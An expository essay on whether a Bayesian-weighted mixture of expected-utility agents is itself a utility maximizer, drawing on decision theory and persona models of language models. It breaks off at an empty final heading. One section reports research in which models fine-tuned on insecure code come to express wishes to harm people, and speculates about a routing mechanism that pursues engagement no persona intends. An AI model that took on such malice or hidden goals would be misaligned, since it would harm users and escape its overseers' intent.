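# Is a posterior-weighted mixture of expected-utility maximizers itself a utility maximizer?

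## What is being mixed, and what it means to maximize expected utility

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that assigns a number to every outcome, weights the numbers by the chance of each outcome, and takes the option with the largest total. Philosophers and economists treat this as the standard account of rational choice under risk. A mixture of such agents is a system that contains several of them and assigns each a probability. The mixture is posterior-weighted when the system uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as evidence arrives about which agent fits the context. Some researchers describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in roughly this way. A system made wholly of expected-utility maximizers is sometimes one itself, depending on how it gets from its probabilities to an act and on what changes the probabilities.

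### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities; a certain outcome is just a lottery with one prize. A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a worked example in which a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker gives utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives utility 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2,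 the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

We can measure the gaps between outcomes by asking about lotteries. In the holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until the ticket is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. On a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and both scales would represent the same preferences.

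### The four axioms

All this assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead with an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked when a utility function can describe them. The preferences must meet four conditions.

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Somebody who can form no view at all on whether teaching two more people to read is better than, worse than or as good as helping two more people reach the age of sixty has incomplete preferences.
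2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A car buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, another pair on safety and a third on looks may well break this.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10, and then cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
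4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Bangkok to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Bangkok.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The proof requires a wide range of lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and it treats a nested lottery as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

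An agent's utility function is unique only up to scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Two agents' utilities therefore have no common unit. For example, two travellers might both assign 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, even if the range from 0 to 1 runs from misery to bliss for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Their preferences between lotteries would not reveal this difference. Any rule that adds one agent's utilities to another's needs a common scale based on something other than those preferences.

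The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent makes its choices, so an agent can satisfy the axioms without computing any sums or storing any numbers. A mixture therefore counts as an expected-utility maximizer if its choices fit some single utility function, even if none of the agents in it has that function.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 taken out of both options, so independence requires the two preferences to match. Some philosophers conclude that independence is too strict a demand on rational people.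 Even if they are right, the theorem still implies that a system whose preferences violate independence is not an expected-utility maximizer.

### Why researchers describe language models as mixtures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this by training on text from an enormous number of authors with different goals and beliefs. Working out who is writing an unfinished document can help a model predict the rest, just as it can help a person.

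Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this on a small scale with an incoherent encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels.

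Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and 36 percent only an O-type author, close to the even split in the training text. Each A-type or B-type article makes sense on its own, but an article of one type may contradict an article of the other. Andreas could also recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles made it generate A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because its samples don't give a consistent account of the small world they describe, but that it can easily be made to act like an agent of a given type.

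These toy authors differ only in what they believe. Andreas extends the picture to real text by supposing that each writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and writes accordingly. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that writers also cluster into personas, whose texts share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model infers the persona from the context. As evidence, they fine-tuned a model on truthful answers to one set of questions, and its share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 percent.

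*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the fullest recent version of this idea and comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit the idea to Andreas among others, but they state it carefully and gather the evidence. During pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems. Post-training, in which developers train the model further on dialogues with a user, then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly meet.

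On this view, a training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, models trained to write insecure code, with no explanation, go on to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious person might slip security holes into someone else's program, so the training raises the weight of the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, and the broader malice does not appear. Even after post-training, the model still has a distribution over possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

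Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this covers, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and every aim belongs to a persona running on it. At the other end, the model is an alien agent, nicknamed the shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might produce a simple routing mechanism that switches between personas in whatever way keeps users engaged, even if no persona cares about engagement. This possibility bears directly on mixtures, because such a system would pursue a goal that none of its component agents has.

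One of their experiments shows why they hesitate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a task the model likes (a probability puzzle about dice) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water supply). It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many variants of the test, the model before post-training typically gave about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected what the model wrote in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues do not think that observations like this settle the matter, but they consider the strictest reading, on which fine-tuning only conditions a probability distribution, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

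Their account also doesn't imply that a persona has a utility function. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In the study, an open model, Gemma-3-27B, chose between pairs of tasks while playing various personas, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utility scores to each persona's choices. The scores of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively with those of the default Assistant (r = −0.146), and the study found no clear sign of an underlying preference shared by all the personas. This is some reason to treat personas as components with their own utilities. It is weaker support for calling them expected-utility maximizers, because the scores are based on choices between tasks rather than lotteries, so they don't test independence, and language models sometimes choose inconsistently.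 The theory of mixtures assumes that every component agent is a perfect maximizer, and the question is whether the mixture can still fail to be one.

### How evidence moves the weights

Under Bayes' rule, a component agent's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that agent is the right one. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 0.5, and a prompt arrives that has probability 0.04 under agent 1 and 0.01 under agent 2. The products are 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.025, gives posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

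The same calculation is quicker with odds. Multiplying prior odds of 1:1 by a likelihood ratio of 4:1 gives posterior odds of 4:1. A second prompt that favoured agent 1 just as strongly, and was independent of the first, would raise the odds to 16:1, or probabilities of about 94% and 6%.

The encyclopedia shows how close a trained network can come to this ideal. If the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then a single A proposition rules out a B-type author. It is also twice as likely to come from an A-type author as from an O-type one, who writes A propositions only half the time. After five A propositions in a row, the odds for an A-type author over an O-type one are 32:1. A perfect Bayesian would therefore misjudge an article only when an O-type author drew all five opening propositions from one side, which occurs in one article out of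 48. The best possible score at the fifth token is thus 97.9 percent, and Andreas measured 98 percent for the trained network.

Large models follow the rule less exactly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, wrote a model's belief in a persona in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

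They tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. They filled its context with up to 128 questions answered as, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist would answer them, and measured how likely the model's next answer was to match. The predicted curve is S-shaped. The first few examples have little effect, then behaviour changes quickly around the point of even odds and levels off. Across five personas, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

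The weights departed systematically from strict Bayesian updating in one way. Under strict updating, N independent examples of equal strength count N times as much as one, but in the fitted equation they count only N raised to the power 1 − α times as much, where α is a positive number estimated from the data. If α were 0.5, four examples that each favoured a persona by 4:1 would count as two and give odds of 16:1, whereas strict updating gives 256:1. Real weights thus seem to move in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but more slowly, so the term "posterior weight" idealizes them somewhat.

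### From weights to a choice

There are at least four ways to turn a set of weights into a choice from a menu, which is the set of options available in one decision.

The draw-once rule picks one component agent at random, with probability equal to its weight, and acts as that agent from then on. The redraw rule draws again at every choice, regardless of which agent acted before. The top-choice rule adds up the weights of the agents that would choose each option and takes the option with the highest total. The averaging rule multiplies each agent's expected utility for an option by the agent's weight, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest sum.

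A small example shows how the four rules differ. Agent 1 assigns options A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8, and agent 2 assigns them 0, 1 and 0.8. We assume these utilities are on a common scale. Each agent's favourite is the other's worst option, but both find C nearly as good as their favourite. With the weights at 50/50, the four rules give the following results.

| Rule | Choice at equal weights |
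|---|---|
| Draw-once | A every time or B every time, with an even chance of each |
| Redraw | A or B, with a fresh even chance at every choice |
| Top-choice | A tie: A and B have weight 0.5 each behind them, C has none |
| Averaging | C, which scores 0.8 against 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B |

Only averaging can select the compromise, C, because the other three rules use only the agents' first choices, and C is nobody's first choice. The top-choice rule produces a tie only because the weights are equal, so any evidence in favour of one agent breaks it.

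It is not obvious which rule a language model follows. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object makes up each answer as it goes, consistently with its earlier answers, without first settling on an object. If the human gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

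A player who had drawn once could not do that. But the chatbot also differs from the pure redraw rule, because its earlier answers remain in the conversation and limit later ones, whereas the redraw rule includes no record of who acted before. Shanahan and colleagues also noted that the chatbot could easily be made to commit to an object by having it first write the object down in notes hidden from the user.

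Which rule a model resembles also depends on its sampling settings. A developer can have the model pick its next token at random according to the probabilities, which resembles the two drawing rules, or always take the most probable token, which is closer to the top-choice rule. No setting in ordinary text generation corresponds to averaging utilities. When Bigelow and colleagues write a model's output as a mixture, the weights multiply the probability of each response under each persona. The formula doesn't include utilities, so an option gets no credit for being every persona's second choice.

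## Drawing one agent and acting as it throughout

A system can follow the draw-once rule without making a random draw or storing the result, so a language model could follow the rule even though it appears to do neither. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that a mixture with no memory of a draw behaves exactly as if it had made one, as long as it counts its own past actions as evidence about which component agent is acting.

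### A mixture that learns from its own actions

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment issues an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the sequence so far is called the history. Formally, an agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action. It has no random number generator or internal memory. Alexander and colleagues were motivated by sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of filling offices by lot. They look for a function that acts as an agent chosen by lot would, though it isn't obvious that such a function exists. A programmer could easily write an agent that checks the computer's clock at the start and plays as agent 1 in the morning and agent 2 in the afternoon, but no function of the history alone reproduces that behavior.

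For a random draw, such a function does exist. Let wᵢ be the starting weight of agent i, and let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that agent i would take all the actions in history h, given the observations and rewards in it. The mixture takes action y after history h with probability

P(y | h) = [w₁·P₁(hy) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(hy)] / [w₁·P₁(h) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(h)]

where hy is the history h followed by the action y. This is the same as averaging the component agents' own probabilities for y, with each agent weighted by wᵢ·Pᵢ(h) divided by the sum of all such products. Those are the posterior weights that Bayes' rule gives when the evidence is the list of actions taken so far.

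In the running example, agent 1 always picks A and agent 2 always picks B, and each has weight 0.5. The mixture's first action is A or B with even odds. If it is A, agent 2 could not have produced it, so agent 2's weight falls to zero and the mixture picks A from then on. The mixture therefore behaves as if it had drawn one agent at random at the start and acted as that agent throughout.

With noisier agents, the mixture commits to one agent gradually. Suppose agent 1 picks A with probability 0.8 at every turn and agent 2 picks it with probability 0.3. The mixture's first action is A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. After an A, agent 1's weight rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and the probability of another A rises to about 0.664. The probability of two As in a row is then 0.55 × 0.664 = 0.365. Drawing one agent at the start and acting as it throughout gives the same probability,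 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.365. Under the redraw rule, the probability is 0.55² = 0.3025.

The two answers of 0.365 agree because of a cancellation. To find the probability that the mixture takes all the actions in a history, we multiply its probabilities for each of them. Each is a fraction, and the top of one fraction is the bottom of the next, so everything cancels except the last top and the first bottom. The first bottom is the sum of the starting weights, which is 1. What remains is

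w₁·P₁(h) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(h)

and this is exactly the probability that an agent drawn at the start would take those actions. Alexander and colleagues write the argument as an induction on the length of the history. An observation leaves both sides of the equation unchanged, because no agent chose it, and an action multiplies both sides by the same amount.

The theorem applies to one run at a time. Like the chatbot in the previous section's game of twenty questions, the memoryless mixture might name a different object when the player regenerates its final reply, because each regeneration starts from the same history and samples again from the same posterior weights. A player can distinguish the mixture from a system that drew once only by rewinding the conversation, so the chatbot's behaviour is compatible with following the draw-once rule within each conversation. In ordinary text generation,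 a model conditions on its own earlier words, as the theorem requires. Bigelow and colleagues found that repeated examples count for less than strict updating implies. If that also holds for a model's own words, the model would settle on one component agent more slowly than the ideal mixture.

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) builds an agent that does not learn from its own actions and updates its weights only in response to observations. At each step the agent can sample a hypothesis from its current weights and act on it, then sample again at the next. If nothing informative happens between steps, this is the redraw rule.

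Ortega's reason is that each hypothesis in this model covers both how to act and how the world works. Suppose one hypothesis is that the climate is wet and people carry umbrellas, and the other is that it is dry and they don't. An agent that samples the wet hypothesis, and so picks up an umbrella, should not conclude that rain has become more likely. This is a good objection to counting actions as evidence about the world, but it is weaker against Alexander and colleagues' mixture, where the hypotheses share the same environment and differ only over which agent is acting.

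### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists have known a closely related result since 1953. A player in a game with several moves can pick a complete plan at random before the game and follow it, which is called a mixed strategy, or randomize separately at each decision, which is called a behaviour strategy. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states Harold Kuhn's result that every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point in the game with the same probability if and only if the game has perfect recall. Perfect recall means that the rules let players remember everything they knew and chose at earlier moves. Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, but Kuhn also proved that it is necessary.

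The draw-once rule is a mixed strategy over component agents, and the formula above is an equivalent behaviour strategy. The history contains every past action, so the agent has perfect recall.

A one-player example in Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) shows what goes wrong without a single draw. The player chooses between A and B twice, and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. A mixed strategy, which randomizes once over plans for both moves, can produce two As half the time and two Bs the other half. Suppose instead that the player randomizes separately at each move, choosing A with probability p at the first and q at the second. To rule out A followed by B, either p must be 0 or q must be 1. But if p is 0, the player never produces two As, and if q is 1, the player never produces two Bs. Redrawing the agent at each move has the same problem, because it keeps no record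 of which agent acted before.

### The mixture's expected reward

Once we know that the mixture produces each history with the weighted average of its component agents' probabilities, its expected reward follows by addition. Multiply the probability of each history by the total reward in it, then sum over all histories. Sums preserve averages, so

expected reward of the mixture = w₁·R₁ + … + wₙ·Rₙ

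where Rᵢ is agent i's expected reward in the same environment. Two equally weighted agents that expect rewards of 10 and 4 make a mixture that expects 7. Alexander and colleagues value this result because it rules out surprises. Someone who combines several agents with different weaknesses might worry that the weaknesses will compound, and under this rule they can't, at least as measured by expected reward.

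The calculation works for any function that assigns a number to each history, not only for rewards from the environment. The function could be the utility function of one component agent or a function that belongs to none of them. The formula is therefore a way to test any proposal about what the mixture as a whole maximizes.

### Why no single utility function fits

The mixture maximizes a utility function U over outcomes only if every component agent with positive weight also maximizes U. This is because the mixture's expected U is the weighted average of the agents' expected U, and an average reaches the highest possible value only if everything in it does. For example, if the highest possible expected U is 10, and one of two equally weighted agents achieves 10 while the other achieves 8, the mixture achieves 9.

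Suppose the mixture must choose between two lotteries, L and M, where agent 1 strictly prefers L and agent 2 strictly prefers M. The mixture takes L if it draws agent 1 and M if it draws agent 2, so both must be optimal for U, which means U gives them the same expected value. Each strict disagreement between component agents adds an equation of this kind, and enough of these equations force U to be constant.

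In the running example, agent 1 prefers A to B and agent 2 prefers B to A, so U(A) = U(B). Agent 1 also prefers A to C, with utilities of 1 and 0.8, while agent 2 prefers C to A, with utilities of 0.8 and 0, so U(A) = U(C). U must therefore give all three options the same value.

That example relies on agents who want different things. The conclusion also holds for agents who agree on the order of every outcome. Take two travellers who both like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, with utilities of 1 and 0. Bangkok has utility 0.75 for the first traveller and 0.25 for the second. Offer them Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. For any p between 0.25 and 0.75, the first traveller takes Bangkok and the second takes the ticket. U must therefore make Bangkok exactly as good as the ticket throughout that range. At p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 this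 means

U(Bangkok) = 0.4·U(Cardiff) + 0.6·U(Amsterdam)

U(Bangkok) = 0.6·U(Cardiff) + 0.4·U(Amsterdam)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives U(Cardiff) = U(Amsterdam), and then Bangkok must have the same value as well.

The general proof follows the same pattern for any two component agents that rank some lotteries differently, provided neither is indifferent between all outcomes. Let d be the list of changes in each outcome's probability from lottery M to lottery L, which must add up to zero. Let u·d be the sum of each outcome's utility times its change in probability. An agent with utilities u prefers L to M exactly when u·d is positive.

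1. Shift each agent's utilities so that they add up to zero, and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. This alters no preference. Because the two agents rank some lotteries differently, their lists u₁ and u₂ are still different, and so u₁·u₂ is less than 1.
2. Let d = u₁ − u₂. Then u₁·d = 1 − u₁·u₂, which is positive, and u₂·d = u₁·u₂ − 1, which is negative. The agents strictly disagree about this step. If the step is too large to be possible, shrink it, and start from a lottery that gives every outcome some chance.
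3. Because both inequalities are strict, they survive any small enough change to d. The agents therefore disagree on an open set of comparisons, meaning one with room to move in every direction, like the range of p above.
4. U·d must be zero throughout that set. Change d slightly by moving a little more probability from outcome k to outcome j. U·d must be zero before and after the change, so U(j) = U(k). This works for any pair of outcomes, so U is constant.

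A constant utility function makes every choice optimal, so it fits the mixture only in the way it fits a system that chooses at random. It also fails to capture the mixture's preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam. Both travellers pick Cardiff, so the mixture always does too. A utility function that described this preference would have to rank Cardiff higher, and no function that does so can satisfy the equations.

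The mixture can still maximize utility in some narrow cases. If the component agents have the same preferences, so does the mixture. If one agent is indifferent to everything, the mixture can still maximize the other agent's utility, provided the indifferent agent happens to choose as the other would. The proof also depends on a wide range of lotteries being available. If the agents agreed on every available choice, their mixture would look like a single maximizer.

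Once the system has drawn agent 1, it maximizes agent 1's expected utility for the rest of the run, and no money pump can exploit it. The failure in the derivation appears only when we judge the system's whole policy before the draw, including the chance that it draws agent 2.

### What the draw costs the component agents

Judged before the draw, the policy can also be worse for every component agent than an available alternative. In the running example, the draw leads to A or B with equal probability. Agent 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, and agent 2 has the opposite values, so each expects 0.5. Option C, which the averaging rule picks, would give each of them 0.8. Both agents would be better off with C, so the draw is Pareto-dominated. This comparison doesn't need a common scale, because each agent compares 0.5 with 0.8 in its own units.

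The problem remains when the weights are uneven. If agent 1 has weight w, the draw gives agent 1 an expected utility of w and agent 2 one of 1 − w. C is at least as good for both whenever w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the agent with the larger weight prefers the draw to C, but a lottery can still do better. At w = 0.9, the draw gives the agents 0.9 and 0.1, while a coin toss between A and C gives them 0.9 and 0.4. In this example, for every w strictly between 0 and 1, some mix of C with one agent's favourite beats the draw.

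This loss depends on a compromise being available. With only A and B, anything that helps one agent hurts the other, so nothing dominates the draw. Even with a compromise available, agent 1 would not want to undo the draw after winning it, because A gives it a utility of 1 and the compromise gives it only 0.8. The loss exists only in expectation, before the draw, but that is also when the system's designer has to choose a rule.

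### Utility functions over whole histories

The derivation considered only utilities over outcomes such as A, B and C, but a utility function could instead cover entire histories, including the system's own actions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the standard construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, he sets the utility of action a after history h to 1 if the policy would take a there, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step and any departure gets less, so the policy maximizes this function. The same construction works for a robot that constantly twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A.

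Shah's construction assumes a deterministic policy, but we can adapt it to the draw-once rule. In the running example, give a utility of 1 to any history in which every choice is A or every choice is B, and 0 to all others. The mixture always produces a history with utility 1, so it is optimal under a utility function that isn't constant. The earlier proof doesn't apply because this function's outcomes include the system's own choices, so a history in which the system chose B can't be offered as a prize for choosing A.

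So the objection is correct. But under the new function, always choosing A is just as good as making the draw, and so is drawing with weights of 99 to 1. The weights, which distinguish one mixture from another, have no effect on the score.

A different function over histories would not help, because the mixture's expected score is always the average of its component agents' scores and so can't be higher than all of them. Alexander and colleagues prove a more general version for any measure that adds up expected rewards across environments. They show that an agent that scores strictly higher than every slightly different agent must be deterministic in every history it can reach. Their proof treats an agent that randomizes between two actions as an even mixture of two near-copies, one slightly more likely to take the first action and the other slightly more likely to take the second. The original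 agent's score is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both.

Shah uses the construction to argue that "maximizes some expected utility" is a vacuous description when utilities can cover whole histories, and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has little interesting content in that setting. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also discusses a creature that twitches, and argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences. The component agents here have preferences over A, B and C. A utility function that assigns higher utility to repeating the first choice replaces those preferences with a preference that neither agent holds.

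### Maximizing a function of the choice probabilities

A more substantial objection keeps the outcomes and gives up the requirement that utility be linear in probability. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study agents that choose a probability p(z) for each option z on the menu so as to maximize

the sum over all options of u(z)·p(z) − c(p(z))

where c is a convex function, one that curves upwards. The first term is ordinary expected utility. The second can make spreading the probability worthwhile. For example, let c(p) be p·log p, so that subtracting it adds the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With two options of utility 1 and 0, the best choice is then to take the better option about 73 percent of the time. An expected-utility maximizer would take it every time.

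Economists often model choices as made by a population whose members have different utilities, or by one person whose utilities vary at random. On a single menu, the draw-once mixture is a model of this kind. In an additive random utility model, each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026), a paper on route choice, notes that every such model can be rewritten as the maximization of a perturbed function of the choice probabilities. So the mixture's choice probabilities on a single menu maximize a function of this kind.

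*Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) explains what that something is. Suppose a planner must send fixed shares of a crowd to each option, and assigns people so that their total utility is as high as possible. The function gives that highest total for each set of shares, and the shares that people would choose for themselves maximize it. In the running example, half of the crowd has agent 1's utilities and half has agent 2's. We can compare the planner's total per person with the utility each agent expects when a single random act, with probabilities equal to the shares, applies to both agents.

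| Choice probabilities | Planner's total | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half A, half C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The mixture's own probabilities give the highest planner's total, which is 1. The planner reaches that total by assigning everyone of agent 1's type to A and everyone of agent 2's type to B. But a mixture performs only one act, which affects the utility of both component agents. When the act is A, the planner's total includes agent 1's high utility and leaves out agent 2's low utility. The same policy can therefore maximize the planner's function and still be Pareto-dominated by C.

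The planner's function also isn't an expected utility. Always choosing A scores 0.5, and so does always choosing B, so an expected-utility function would have to give a coin toss between them 0.5 too. The planner's function gives it 1. The mixture therefore does maximize something, as the objection claims, but not expected utility.

We could still try to explain the mixture as an agent with a stable but nonlinear preference over lotteries, which randomizes to get the lottery it likes best. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) shows that any such agent whose choices are random at all must violate regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.

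Adding an option to a menu can make another option more likely to be chosen, because options can complement each other. Suppose an agent prefers a coin toss between A and B to anything else, but slightly prefers a third option, D, to A alone. If offered only A and D, it might always choose D. If B is added, it tosses the coin, and the probability of A rises from 0 to 0.5.

Setting ties aside, a draw-once mixture of expected-utility maximizers can't do this, because any component agent that picks A from the larger menu would also have picked it from the smaller one. Adding an option therefore never makes A more likely. Since the mixture is random and satisfies regularity, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' result implies that it isn't randomizing to reach a lottery it prefers, under any preference over lotteries, linear or otherwise. The planner's function gives the right choice probabilities,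 but it doesn't represent such a preference.

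## Independence and transitivity when the weights stay fixed

Regularity is one of four conditions that together describe exactly which choice frequencies a mixture of expected-utility maximizers can produce. Suppose we measure these frequencies by offering a system the same menu a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same starting weights. The draw-once rule and the redraw rule then give the same results, because each conversation contains only one choice. The system takes each option with probability equal to the total weight of the component agents that like it best.

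### Four conditions on choice frequencies

*Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) considers rules that assign a choice probability to every lottery in every finite menu. It proves that such a rule comes from some fixed distribution over expected-utility maximizers if and only if it meets four conditions.

1. Monotone: the rule satisfies regularity, so adding a lottery never makes another one more likely.
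2. Linear: mixing every lottery on a menu with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
3. Extreme: the system never takes a lottery that is a blend of other lotteries on the menu.
4. Mixture continuous: if we blend two menus, the choice probabilities do not jump as we vary the proportions.

Linearity is the independence axiom restated for probabilities, and it holds for the mixture because independence holds for each agent in it. The two travellers from before agree about Cardiff and Amsterdam but value Bangkok at 0.75 and 0.25. With equal weights, their mixture has a 50 percent chance of picking Bangkok over an even gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If both options are then given a 50 percent chance of turning into Amsterdam, the traveller who likes Bangkok more values the Bangkok option at 0.375 and the gamble at 0.25, and the other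 traveller values them at 0.125 and 0.25. Every value has halved, so neither traveller switches, and the mixture still picks each option half the time.

Extremeness means that a mixture that chooses A half the time and B half the time never chooses a coin toss between them when all three are on the menu, because agent 1 prefers A to the toss and agent 2 prefers B to it.

We blend two menus by mixing each option on one with each option on the other in a fixed proportion. An expected-utility maximizer picks the blend of its two favourites whatever the proportion, so the mixture's choice probabilities do not jump as the proportion changes. Ordinary continuity is a stronger condition, and a mixture of finitely many agents does not satisfy it. For example, when the ticket's chance of Cardiff rises past 0.25, the probability that the travellers' mixture takes Bangkok drops at once from 1 to 0.5.

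None of the four conditions is redundant, and Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) contains a counterexample for each. One counterexample has only two prizes, so a lottery is described by the chance of winning the second. Any expected-utility maximizer that prefers one prize to the other wants that chance as high or as low as possible. Given a menu of chances 0, 0.5 and 1, the counterexample's rule chooses 0 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The rule is monotone, linear and continuous, but a mixture of such maximizers would never choose 0.5.

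The supplement also covers ties, which occur on some menus for every mixture of finitely many agents. For example, one traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 75 percent chance of Cardiff. Gul and Pesendorfer let the agents break ties with a second, randomly drawn utility function and prove that all four conditions still hold.

Choice frequencies also reveal the weights. Lin (2026) gives a short proof in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, and the travellers illustrate the idea. When the choice is between Bangkok and a ticket with chance p of Cardiff, the probability of choosing Bangkok is the total weight of agents whose utility for Bangkok is above p. As p rises, this probability falls from 1 to 0.5 at p = 0.25 and from 0.5 to 0 at p = 0.75, so an observer can read off both utilities and both weights.

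Recovering the weights from choice frequencies requires lotteries. With four sure prizes, an even mixture of agents who rank A>B>C>D and B>A>D>C produces the same frequencies on every menu as an even mixture of A>B>D>C and B>A>C>D. The two mixtures differ on a menu of four coin tosses, each paying A or B on heads and C or D on tails. The toss between A and C is chosen with probability 0.5 in the first mixture and 0 in the second, where no agent prefers both A to B and C to D. Even with lotteries, the weights can be unrecoverable if the agents depart from expected utility. Lin shows this for weighted expected utility, a well-known generalization, when there are four or more prizes.

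Random choice therefore does not by itself violate independence. The travellers' mixture does not maximize any non-constant utility function over the three cities, but a test of independence alone would not reveal this.

### Random preferences and added noise

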